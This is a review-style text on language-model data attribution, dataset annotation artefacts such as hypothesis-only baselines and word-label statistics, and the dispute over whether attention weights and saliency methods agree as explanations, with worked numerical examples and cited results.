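In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the training data one property at a time. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as a new function that always returns the same value. They measured recall, the fraction of a fact's N source documents that a method placed in its top N. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 and EK-FAC's from 0.70 to 0.45. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the query reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero. BM25 did well throughout because the function's unique name appeared in both the query and the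 sources.

Low recall with 50 documents isn't necessarily an error if the aim is to predict the effect of removing one example, since the other 49 still state the fact. But Yu and colleagues also found a weakness in the scores themselves. The evidence for a fact sits in a few tokens of a document, and the standard score averages over all of them. The usual loss, −log p, makes this worse because its gradient shrinks as the model becomes confident. They replaced it with the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)]. The two gradients are related by:

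∇(−log p) = (1 − p) · ∇(−log[p/(1 − p)])

When a model predicts a token with 99% probability, the usual gradient is only 1% of the log-odds gradient, even though that token may be the one that states the fact. In one experiment with 50 documents per fact, plus distracting documents, the gradient dot product had a recall of 0.01. Scoring only each document's top ten tokens raised recall to 0.30, changing the loss raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00.

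Part of this improvement carried over to a removal test on real facts. Yu and colleagues deleted the highest-ranked documents, retrained the model and measured how much factual accuracy it lost. With the log-odds loss, the drop for TRAK grew from 8% to 40%. With both changes, the drop grew from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC and from 7% to 23% for the gradient dot product. Selecting the top tokens made little difference in this test.

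Fine-tuning on invented facts is still quite different from pretraining on billions of words. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained models similar to GPT-2 from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contain a given property. For example, they removed sentences with reflexives, which teach a model to prefer "The boy hurt himself" to "The boy hurt herself". They kept only the test sentences that the model trained on all the data got right and the model trained on the filtered data got wrong. They then checked how many of the ten most influential training sentences had the property.

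The best influence method reached 86% for phrases such as "There are few cars", but only 30% for reflexives, 35% for facts in a general corpus and 26% for facts in Wikipedia. BM25 reached 100% on reflexives, presumably because the two test sentences differ only in "himself" and "herself", but it did worse than the best influence method on facts. These scores come from a contrastive ranking, which subtracts a sentence's influence on the wrong answer from its influence on the right one. For reflexives, the ranking was much less useful without this subtraction, which requires the user to know the right answer.

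Many of the apparent misses were still relevant. A sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but it could help a model learn that "boy" goes with masculine pronouns. For facts in Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences found by one method mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris but not France, and 19% mentioned both. Some of the partial matches were probably artefacts of the method, since scaling all gradients to the same size favours very short texts such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Others may have really influenced the model. Removing the sentences about a fact lowered accuracy on Wikipedia facts by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5%, so the models evidently got many answers right using less direct evidence. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model with a single random seed, and their models were far smaller than current ones.

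### Influence and support

As with documents in a prompt, the training texts that influenced an answer are not always the ones that support it. A hundred sentences about Paris might make a model more likely to name Paris as a capital, even if none of them says that it is one. An encyclopedia article that does say so may have had no effect, either because the model had already learned the fact or because the article was never in the training data.

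In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) rank the documents in a collection by how likely they are to contain the information in a given response, so that an auditor can inspect the first few. They wrote 3,537 encyclopedia articles about things that do not exist and continued training nine language models on them. The collection also includes paraphrases, which count as correct sources, and "anti-documents", which keep an article's topic and much of its wording but remove or alter the facts that answer the questions. The test counts anti-documents as wrong answers because they do not support the response, even though the models were trained on them too and one might well have influenced a response, for instance by making the subject more familiar.

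The best of eleven text-search methods placed a correct source in the top ten for 37.3% of responses on average. A ranker that Li and colleagues trained on known response-source pairs reached 52.2%. Its best result was 77.2%, on plain questions, but it reached only 17.7% on indirectly worded ones. The comparison did not include influence functions, so it does not show whether they find supporting documents more or less reliably than these methods. Li and colleagues warn that a high rank is evidence that a document supports the answer but does not prove that the document caused it. To establish the cause, an auditor would still have to remove the document and retrain the model.

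## What can be learned from a whole dataset instead of one prediction?

Tracing one response to a few documents does not tell a developer what a model has learned from its training data as a whole. Many artefacts are invisible in a single example. If a photo caption mentions a man playing the guitar and a crowd worker writes "The man is sleeping" as a contradiction, the pair is correctly labelled and looks normal. The problem is visible only across the dataset, where many other contradictions also mention sleep. As Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) point out in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, people reason about examples one by one, whereas a model can pick up any pattern that recurs across the dataset.

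### Hiding part of the input

A partial-input baseline tests whether a model can do a task without information that the task is supposed to require. The researcher keeps one part of the input, deletes the rest from every training and test example, and trains a new model on what remains. In NLI, researchers usually keep the hypothesis and delete the premise. Since the label describes a relation between the two sentences, a model trained this way should do no better than always predicting the most common label.

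In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier that uses only the words and word pairs in the hypothesis. On SNLI (Stanford Natural Language Inference), a dataset of about 570,000 premise-hypothesis pairs whose premises are photo captions, it got 67.0% of the labels right, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MNLI's two test sets, it got 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35%.

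Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran a neural version of the hypothesis-only test on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. On six of them, it beat always guessing the most common label. The MNLI result is on development data.

| Dataset | Where the hypotheses came from | Hypothesis only (%) | Most common label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Written by crowd workers | 69.0 | 34.3 |
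| MNLI | Written by crowd workers | 55.5 | 35.5 |
| SPR | Filled-in templates about an event's participants | 86.6 | 65.4 |
| SciTail | Science questions turned into statements | 66.6 | 60.0 |
| JOCI | Generated automatically | 62.6 | 57.3 |
| FN+ | The premise with one word replaced | 61.1 | 57.5 |

On the other four datasets, the model simply learned to give the most common label.

The score alone doesn't show which cues the model used, so both teams looked for them. Many of the cues in SNLI come from how people write hypotheses when they work quickly. Workers had to write one sentence for each label, and saying that someone is sleeping contradicts almost any activity. The word "cat" is associated with contradiction, probably because so many of the photos show dogs. The instructions may have added to the problem, since their sample entailment was that there were animals outdoors, and "animal"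 and "outdoors" are among the words most typical of entailment in the dataset. Length is also a cue, because 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven tokens or fewer, while the median neutral one has nine.

In FN+, replacing a word with a bad paraphrase often leaves an ungrammatical sentence, such as "That is the way the system creations". In a sample of hypotheses that the model labelled correctly, 88% of the entailed ones were grammatical, but only 20% of the others were. The model may therefore have been detecting bad grammar.

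The high score on SPR is less clearly a fault. Its hypotheses concern, for instance, whether some experts or a campaign were sentient, which anyone can judge without the premise. Poliak and colleagues treat such real-world regularities as a separate category, since using them is not strictly wrong. They still want to know which examples need the premise, because those examples test inference.

### Partial inputs in current benchmarks

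Language models now write a lot of test data, and that data contains its own cues. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports high hypothesis-only accuracy on NLI data from three language models. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on another model's hypotheses than on SNLI, which suggests that hypotheses from different language models share some cues.

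In multiple-choice tests, the equivalent baseline sees the answer choices but not the question. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports 51% accuracy without the question or image on MMMU Pro, a test of ten-choice questions about images. Accuracy was 61% on a language-model-generated version of MMLU, a general-knowledge test. These figures can depend on training a model to exploit the choices. Without such training, the 4-billion-parameter model used in the experiment reached only 23% from the choices alone on another benchmark, MMLU-Pro.

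A model that reasons before answering can also succeed without seeing the question by inferring from the choices what the question probably was, and then solving it. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found this strategy alongside shallower ones, and concludes that choices-only accuracy does not by itself establish that a dataset or model is flawed. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit that has three language models answer each item without its question, supports this conclusion. Models scored much higher on items that they could answer from the choices alone, but slightly lower on items that the toolkit flagged as containing a shortcut.

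The same kind of baseline has exposed a weakness in tests of whether a system can find the step where an AI agent's run went wrong. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tried rules that use only a step's position in the run. On 34 failed runs of one agent on an airline task, the best such rule could reach 88%. Annotators had usually marked the step where the agent gave up, so choosing the last step was nearly always right. The researchers replayed this benchmark's runs and could verify a decisive step in only 11.1% of failures. When they scored only those failures, position was almost useless.

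### What a partial-input score can establish

Gururangan and colleagues used their hypothesis-only classifier to split the test sets into an "easy" part, which it got right, and a "hard" part, which it got wrong. The best of three NLI models scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. They took such gaps as a sign that the models relied heavily on artefacts. However, pairs with an obvious cue may also be easier in other ways, in which case a model that uses both sentences properly would show a gap too.

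A more direct test is to keep the hypothesis and change the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on SNLI and got 70% accuracy from the hypothesis alone and 91% from both sentences. They then took 300 test pairs that a hypothesis-only or word-counting model had labelled correctly and rewrote the premises so that the right label changed. For example, a hypothesis about a girl riding an ox in a desert contradicts the original premise, which is set in a green field, but not the edited one, which puts her on an ox in the Sahara. A model that ignores the premise must give the same answer to both versions, so it can't get both right.

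RoBERTa got about 73% of the edited pairs right, so it was clearly using the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger describe the accuracy as consistently above 70%, but it was only 42% when the edit turned a neutral pair into an entailment. The artefacts may still have determined some predictions, and the researchers accept that the model overcame them in many cases but not all.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) applies the same reasoning to language models that judge where an agent's run failed. It moves a cue elsewhere in the run and leaves the error in place, so any change in the judge's answer must come from the cue. A statistic computed from the data could not show this.

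A low partial-input score doesn't guarantee that a dataset is clean, either. Suppose each premise contains code word A or B, and each hypothesis contains C or D. A with C or B with D means "entailment", and the other two combinations mean "contradiction". If all four combinations are equally common, neither sentence alone helps predict the label, yet a model that sees both can get every example right without understanding either sentence. Feng and colleagues built a three-label version of this pattern into SNLI.

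Feng and colleagues also found a milder case in the original data. BERT scored 70.1% on hypotheses alone and 74.6% when it also saw the last noun of the premise, a gain equal to 15% of its earlier errors. Given the noun "camera" and the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", it answered "contradiction", apparently because children in captions who face a camera are usually smiling. They call this an artefact because the single word should be useless. One could object that people do tend to smile for photographs, so the model had learned a fact about the world, even if that fact is a poor substitute for reading the caption.

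### Counting words

Word counts can suggest which cues a partial-input model has found. Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word w and a label y occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

PMI(w, y) = log [p(w, y) / (p(w) p(y))] = log [p(y | w) / p(y)]

If a word occurs 400 times in data with three equally common labels, and 260 of those times with "contradiction", then p(y | w) is 0.65 and p(y) is 1/3. The ratio is 1.95, so the PMI is ln 1.95, or 0.67 nats. A PMI of 0 means that the word carries no information about that label.

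PMI depends only on the proportion, so a word that occurs once always reaches the maximum for its label. Gururangan and colleagues dealt with this by adding 100 to every count, which pulls rare words towards zero. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a standard significance test instead. If p̂ is the observed share of a word's n occurrences that carry the label, and p₀ is the share expected by chance, then:

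z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

For the word above, the denominator is √(0.222/400) = 0.0236, so z = 0.317/0.0236 = 13.4, which means the observed share is more than 13 standard errors above one third. The table compares this word with a much rarer one and a much more common one. All three are invented examples.

| Occurrences | With "contradiction" | Share | PMI | PMI after adding 100 to each count | z |
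|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.03 | 2.8 |
| 400 | 260 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 13.4 |
| 40,000 | 14,400 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 11.3 |

SNLI has about 28,000 distinct words, so a few dozen would exceed z = 3 by chance. Correcting for that many tests at the 1% level raises the threshold to about 5. The rare word then fails, and the very common one passes easily although its PMI is close to zero. Real examples of such common words are "for" and "to", which have the highest z of all words for the neutral label, probably because people often made a hypothesis neutral by adding a purpose, as in "to catch a stick".

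A high z is strong evidence that a correlation exists, but the correlation may be tiny. At 40,000 occurrences, a share of 34.5% is enough to cross the threshold. The test also assumes that occurrences are independent, and one crowd worker who keeps reusing a favourite phrase can violate that assumption.

Gardner and colleagues show why collecting more data does not help. In their model of a two-label task, annotators start from unbiased examples but discard a fraction r of those that combine a certain word with the "wrong" label. The word's share with the other label then settles at

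p = 1 / (2 − r)

With r = 0.2, this is 56% whatever the dataset's size. More examples only make the difference from 50% easier for the test and for a model to detect.

To find out whether models pick up these weaker cues, Gardner and colleagues gave single-word inputs to a network trained on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. The network gave entailment an average probability 14.7 percentage points higher for the high-z words than for the low-z words. The difference was 12.5 points for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. For a network trained on RTE, an NLI dataset about a hundredth the size of SNLI, the difference for entailment was only 2.2 points. The words do influence the networks, but they acknowledge that a word may matter less in the context of a full input.

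### Is every correlation between a word and a label an artefact?

The z test cannot distinguish "sleeping" in an NLI dataset from "amazing" in a collection of film reviews, and Gardner and colleagues argue that it doesn't need to. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature gives any information about the label, so that p(y | x_i) is uniform for every feature x_i, and they claim that language understanding is such a task. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can occur in a negated, sarcastic or metaphorical sentence and would not judge a review by that word alone. On this view, the correlation between "amazing" and praise reflects how often reviewers use the word in certain ways, and a test of understanding should remove it. They concede that a developer who only wants to sort reviews can use the correlation.

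This is a much broader notion of an artefact than that of Pezeshkpour and colleagues, under which "amazing", like "great", would not count.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that such correlations arise even without annotator bias. Suppose, in a small example based on his, that half of all reviews are positive. Of the positive reviews, 90% use a phrase like "was great" and 10% one like "wasn't bad". Of the negative reviews, 90% use "was bad" and 10% "wasn't great". Then 90% of the reviews containing "great" are positive, because people negate adjectives less than half the time. The correlation would vanish only if they negated exactly half of them, which would not happen in any natural collection of text.

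Eisenstein proposes a second criterion, which is whether changing the feature would change the correct label. If reviewers happen to like pizza and dislike sushi, "pizza" correlates with praise, but replacing it with "sushi" doesn't change whether the review is positive, while replacing "great" with "bad" does. He would concentrate on features like "pizza", which correlate with the label but do not affect it, because such correlations are the most likely to break down in new data. Finding them takes knowledge of the task. A feature can also affect the label without correlating with it. If people negated half of their adjectives, neither "great" nor "wasn't" would correlate with the label, although changing either one would still reverse it.

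Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, describe the same divide with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the feature changes the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label produces the label associated with the feature. Both probabilities are low for a director's name in sentiment classification. "Not" in NLI is often necessary for a contradiction but rarely sufficient, so a good model must use it together with the words around it. Many of the best-known artefacts, including negation and word overlap, are of this second type, and training a model to ignore them would be a mistake.

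*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) also raises a practical objection. Its example is a training set of four texts, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word occurs once with each label, so the set passes the competency test. A model can still memorise the four word pairs and fail on "not very good". Balancing the pairs as well would prevent this memorisation, but it would also leave nothing to learn, because a dataset in which no combination of words predicts the label contains no signal.

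Schwartz and Stanovsky add that some of these correlations are worth learning. For example, people usually enjoy receiving a gift, so a reader who knows nothing else about the situation should assume that they do. Models often need such defaults, even though each is wrong in some contexts.

The z test is therefore best used to produce candidates. It finds the word "for", which an analyst was unlikely to suspect, but someone who understands the task has to decide whether the correlation is a problem. It also misses word overlap, length and any other feature not on its list.

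### Watching a model learn the examples

Dataset cartography, which Swayamdipta and colleagues introduced in 2020, doesn't require a list of features. It records the probability that a model gives to the correct label of each training example after every pass through the data, called an epoch. With E epochs, each example gets a mean and a spread:

μ_i = (1/E) Σ_e p_e(y_i | x_i)

σ_i = √[(1/E) Σ_e (p_e(y_i | x_i) − μ_i)²]

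The two numbers place the example on a map with three main regions. The values below are invented.

| Probability of the correct label over five epochs | Mean | Spread | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.03 | Easy to learn |
| 0.20, 0.80, 0.30, 0.90, 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.27 | Ambiguous |
| 0.05, 0.10, 0.08, 0.04, 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.03 | Hard to learn |

Mislabelled examples tend to end up in the hard region because their labels conflict with the rest of the data. Examples with a strong artefact should be easy, since the model can get them right once it has learned the cue.

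Gardner and colleagues found evidence for this when they ran their z test on the ambiguous examples of SNLI. These had far fewer significant correlations between words and labels than a random sample of the same size, for weak cues as well as strong ones. Models trained on the ambiguous examples also generalise better to new kinds of data. But an example can be easy because it is clear, and the map doesn't show why an example is easy, so an analyst still has to read the easy examples and guess what they share. The map is also specific to one model and one training run.

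A related measure, pointwise V-information, estimates how much usable information an input contains for a given kind of model. Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed it in 2022. It requires training one model g′ on the real inputs and another, g, on empty inputs, which can learn only how common each label is:

PVI(x → y) = log₂ g′(y | x) − log₂ g(y | ∅)

With three balanced labels, g gives each a probability of one third. If g′ gives the correct label 0.9, the example has log₂(2.7) = 1.43 bits of usable information. If g′ gives the correct label 0.1, the value is −1.74 bits, meaning that the input led the model away from the correct label.

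Training g′ on hypotheses alone turns this into a partial-input baseline for individual examples. If the hypothesis-only model gives the correct label a probability of 0.8, then 1.26 of the 1.43 bits were available without the premise. That makes the example a poor test of inference, but it doesn't show whether the full model used the hypothesis, the premise or both. The value also depends on the model as well as the text, because a stronger model can extract information that a weaker one cannot.

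### Testing behaviour on groups of examples

To learn what a trained model relies on, we have to change its inputs systematically. A contrast set consists of an ordinary test example and a few slightly edited versions, most of which have a different correct label. The usual measure is consistency, the share of sets in which the model gets every example right. A model that follows a shortcut may get the original right and the edited versions wrong. Srikanth and Rudinger's edited premises work on the same principle.

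Editors can introduce new artefacts. Gardner and colleagues examined contrast sets for IMDB and for BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about paragraphs. In BoolQ, the edits changed the answer somewhat less than half of the time, and the edited questions had almost no significant word cues left. In IMDB, every edit reversed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many cues as the originals. This is expected, because a word the editor leaves unchanged can become a cue for the opposite label. Gardner and colleagues recommend changing the label in about half of the edits, independently of which words change. Their proof that this works relies on assumptions that human editors cannot fully meet.

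CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues published in 2020, organises such tests by the ability they probe, such as negation or the handling of names. It borrows its three kinds of test from software engineering:

- **Minimum functionality tests** are simple examples with a known label. "The film was not good" should come out negative.
- **Invariance tests** change something irrelevant, for instance an actor's name, and the prediction should stay the same.
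- **Directional tests** make a change with a predictable effect. Adding "I hated the ending" should not make a review more positive.

Templates can generate hundreds of cases for each test, and each test produces a failure rate. An invariance test only makes sense for features that are irrelevant to the label. As Joshi and colleagues note, a good model should often change its answer when "not" is removed, so testing for overreliance on negation requires keeping "not" and varying the context.

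Changing the context introduces new difficulties, so the measured size of a failure depends on who built the test. Joshi and colleagues measured reliance on word overlap on HANS and on ordinary MNLI pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words also occur in the premise. The table shows accuracy on pairs where the right answer is not entailment.

| Model | HANS (%) | MNLI pairs with high overlap (%) |
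|---|---|---|
| BERT | 12.9 | 82.5 |
| RoBERTa, large version | 56.2 | 93.6 |

RoBERTa has a serious problem by the first measure and almost none by the second, but neither number cleanly measures how much the model relies on overlap. Part of the failure on HANS may be due to unfamiliar grammar, because HANS uses constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives and sentences beginning with "Probably". Ordinary MNLI pairs may contain other cues that give the answer away.

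All of these tests can find only what their designers thought to look for. Feng and colleagues compare this to writing a complete set of software tests for a task. Anyone who could list every possible shortcut would already have a set of rules that solves the task.

Automatic subset discovery searches for groups of similar examples on which the model makes unusually many errors. The usual method embeds each test example and clusters the embeddings, with some preference for clusters in which the errors are alike. A person then reads a few examples from each cluster to work out what they have in common, or a language model describes them.

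Subset discovery searches so many groups that some will have high error rates by chance. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of 10,000 test examples, and a clustering that ignores the errors divides them into 200 groups of 50. Even if every group is equally difficult, about five of them will have an error rate of 20% or more. An algorithm that uses the errors to form the groups will find some with even higher rates. A developer should therefore define the group in words, collect new examples that fit the definition and measure the error rate again. Because subset discovery looks for errors, it will also miss a shortcut that gives the right answer throughout the test set, as the overlap rule nearly always does on MNLI.

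### From many heat maps to a list of suspect words

Saliency can reveal a shortcut even where the model's answers are right, provided that the scores are faithful. To get from single heat maps to a statement about the model, Pezeshkpour and colleagues pool the scores over a validation set, a set of labelled examples kept out of training:

1. Compute saliency scores for every example in the validation set.
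2. Rank the tokens within each example.
3. Combine the rankings and list the tokens that come near the top disproportionately often.
4. Edit the suspect tokens in the validation examples and check whether the predictions change.

Combining ranks means not having to decide how high a score must be to count as important. It also prevents a few texts with very large gradients from dominating the list. The drawback is that every text has a top-ranked token, even if no single word in it mattered much.

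The ranking of tokens depends on how they are counted. Suppose "great" is among the five highest-scoring tokens in 300 of the 400 reviews that contain it, and a numerical rating is among them in 36 of 40. "Great" ranks first by raw count, 300 to 36, but the rating ranks first by proportion, 90% to 75%. Raw counts favour common words, while proportions, like PMI, favour rare words that reached the top five once or twice by chance.

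The pooled list's main advantage over PMI and z is that it depends on the trained model, so it can leave out a correlation that the model never learned. But the list inherits any error in the saliency method, and averaging over more examples will not remove systematic errors. The fourth step is therefore essential, because an edit tests the model directly.

The validation set also has to contain the artefact. If only a handful of its reviews mention a rating, the rating will not rank high on any list. Pezeshkpour and colleagues suggest assembling a small set of difficult examples. They call this step the biggest challenge of the approach, since it is easiest for someone who already suspects an artefact.

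Their own method, training-feature attribution, relaxes this requirement a little by looking for suspect words in the training data. It first uses instance attribution to find the training examples that most influenced a prediction, then scores the tokens in those examples. One version scores them using the gradient of the influence score with respect to the training example's embeddings. Another trains a small classifier to distinguish the most influential examples from the least influential ones by their words, then selects the words with the largest weights. Either version can reveal a pattern in the training data that the test example does not contain.

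Lists of words don't help much with abstract artefacts such as word overlap, so Pezeshkpour and colleagues instead examine heat maps of the influential training examples.

### Describing a dataset in words

More recent methods use language models to put such patterns into words. In the simplest version, one model is given samples from two groups of texts and generates possible differences, such as "contains a complaint about the price". A second model then checks each description against further texts. The two groups could be entailments and contradictions, or examples that a classifier labelled correctly and incorrectly. These descriptions can capture tone, topic or structure, which word counts cannot. However, the first model can use only as many texts as fit into its prompt, and it is likely to propose differences that are already familiar.

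*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses learned features to generate hypotheses. A sparse autoencoder is a network that converts a text's embedding into a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one text. The method selects the features that best predict the label. A language model then describes each selected feature, using examples of texts that activate it strongly and texts that do not. Because selection happens before the language model is used, it can cover the whole dataset and include features the language model would not have proposed.

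The result is a correlation in the data, so it has the same limits as PMI and z. A feature such as "mentions that someone is asleep" might predict contradiction very well without affecting a particular classifier. The description can also be wrong or too broad, in which case a developer who edits examples to match it would be testing something other than the feature that predicted the label.

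## How far do the methods agree, and what does agreement show?

Researchers usually have no independent record of which words or training examples a model relied on. Many have therefore compared explanation methods with each other, assuming that a method deserves more trust if its results match those of others. This practice grew out of a dispute about attention weights.

### The dispute over attention

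In the LSTM classifiers of the late 2010s, attention was the last step before the prediction. The network turns each token t into a hidden state h_t, which can depend on the whole text, and gives it a weight α_t. The weights are positive and add up to 1. With two labels, and leaving out a constant, the logit is:

f = θ · Σ_t α_t h_t = Σ_t α_t (θ · h_t)

where θ is a list of trained parameters. Developers often displayed the weights as a heat map and assumed that the brightest words were responsible for the prediction.

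If attention weights explain a model's prediction, they should correlate with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested both expectations in *Attention is not Explanation*.

For the first test they used Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair. If C is the number of token pairs that both rankings put in the same order and D the number that they put in opposite orders, then for n tokens without ties:

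τ = (C − D) / [n(n − 1)/2]

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated rankings and −1 for reversed rankings. The share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order is (1 + τ)/2.

For a BiLSTM, an LSTM that reads the text in both directions, the average correlation between attention and a gradient score was 0.38–0.40 on SST and 0.37 on IMDB, both film review datasets. The average correlation between attention and leave-one-out scores was 0.33–0.34 on SST and 0.30–0.31 on IMDB. On posts about baseball and hockey, neither average exceeded 0.14. In a simpler model, where each hidden state depends on only one token, attention correlated much more strongly with gradients, at 0.65–0.69 on the film reviews. This suggests that the BiLSTM's hidden states are partly responsible for the low correlations. A large weight on the state for "waste" applies to everything the network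 has stored at that position, which may include information from the rest of the review.

Jain and Wallace acknowledge that τ might be low because a text contains many irrelevant words, which the methods rank in no particular order. But such words should also lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out. On average, that correlation was more than 0.2 higher than the one between attention and leave-one-out, with SNLI the only exception.

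The second test replaced only the attention weights and kept the trained network's hidden states. Shuffling the weights at random often barely changed the output. The test also included a search, run separately for each text, for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the predicted probabilities by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was", but the model gave the review a 1% probability of being positive in both cases.

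The formula for the logit shows how this can happen. Suppose a text has three tokens, with θ · h_t equal to 3.0, 3.1 and 2.9, because the LSTM has spread the sentiment of the text over all its hidden states. The weights (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) give a logit of 3.0 and a probability of 95.3%. The weights (0.05, 0.05, 0.90) give 2.9 and 94.9%. The two heat maps highlight different words, but the choice of weights hardly affects the model's prediction. The first word may still be important, because removing it from the text might change all three hidden states.

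In their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the correlation results convincing but rejected the second test. A trained network computes its attention weights from its hidden states, so weights that a researcher inserts by hand do not belong to any trained model. Searching separately for each text also gives the researcher a lot of freedom, since an average IMDB review has 179 weights to adjust and only one output to preserve. They added that attention might provide one explanation, even if it is not the only one.

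They proposed several tests of their own. One replaces the learned weights with equal weights and retrains the model. If accuracy does not fall, the model never needed attention, and its weights cannot settle the dispute either way. On this ground they dropped two news datasets. Another test trains a single adversarial model that imitates the original predictions on all texts while moving its attention as far away as possible. Its loss for each text is

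TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ KL(α_a ‖ α_b)

where TVD measures the difference between the two models' predictions, KL measures the difference between their attention weights, and λ sets how strongly training favours different weights. Such models exist. On IMDB, one had quite different attention from the original model and still matched its performance.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then used each set of weights to guide a simple network that processes each word separately. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of positive examples found with the share of positive predictions that are correct.

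| Dataset | LSTM, learned attention | LSTM, equal weights | Simple network, equal weights | Simple network, LSTM's weights | Simple network, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Diabetes records | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia records | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |

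The original weights helped the simple network on all four datasets, and on three of them it did much worse with the adversary's weights than with the original ones. The learned weights therefore carry information about which words are useful for the task. But this does not show that the LSTM relied on the words it weighted most, because a dictionary of sentiment words might also guide the simple network well. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that researchers looking for the one faithful account of a prediction should be cautious about attention.

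According to *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022), Bastings and Filippova argued in 2020 that the earlier dispute was irrelevant, and that anyone who wants to explain a prediction should use a saliency method because it is designed for that purpose.

Attention weights can also be nearly the same whether a generative model succeeds or fails. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines a model told not to produce a certain word. In the group of cases with most of the failures, the word's mention in the instruction received an average attention weight of 0.011 when the model produced the word anyway and 0.012 when it did not. The words "Do not" received 0.006 either way. The paper cautions that attention shows where information is routed but does not directly show whether the model uses it.

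### Saliency methods compared with one another

If saliency methods are the standard for judging attention, they should at least agree with each other. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) compared attention, LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. The last two approximate Shapley values, with Grad-SHAP building on Integrated Gradients and Deep-SHAP on DeepLIFT. They used each method to explain the predictions of a BiLSTM and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 500 test examples from each of five datasets, two of film reviews and three of sentence pairs. They trained each model three times and averaged the results.

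The mean τ between saliency methods was 0.27, so two methods put about 63% of token pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The mean was 0.43 for the BiLSTM (71% of pairs) and 0.11 for DistilBERT (55%). The mean τ between attention and the saliency methods was 0.17. These averages exclude the comparisons of Integrated Gradients with Grad-SHAP and of DeepLIFT with Deep-SHAP, which are likely to agree because their algorithms are similar. The table shows some of the individual results.

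| Methods compared | BiLSTM, SST-2 | BiLSTM, MNLI | DistilBERT, SST-2 | DistilBERT, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| LIME and Integrated Gradients | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Attention and LIME | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Attention and Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.19 |

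Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT gave nearly the same rankings for the BiLSTM on SST-2 and almost unrelated ones for DistilBERT on the same dataset. The random variation that affects LIME can't explain this difference, because neither method samples altered texts.

The low figures for attention are hard to interpret for the BiLSTM. Its accuracy on IMDB was about the same with equal weights (87.4%) as with learned ones (87.2%), so by Wiegreffe and Pinter's first test, the learned weights made too little difference to explain much about its predictions. They mattered more in DistilBERT, whose accuracy on MNLI fell from 77.9% to 59.9% when the weights were equal.

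### Different measures of agreement

Kendall's τ gives every pair of words the same importance, including pairs that no user would care about. Suppose two methods score a five-word text as follows:

- Method A: (0.90, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01)
- Method B: (0.88, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.06)

Both heat maps would show one bright word and four pale ones. The methods agree on the order of the four word pairs that include the bright word and disagree on the other six, so Kendall's τ is (4 − 6)/10 = −0.2. Pearson's correlation, which compares the scores themselves, is 0.997.

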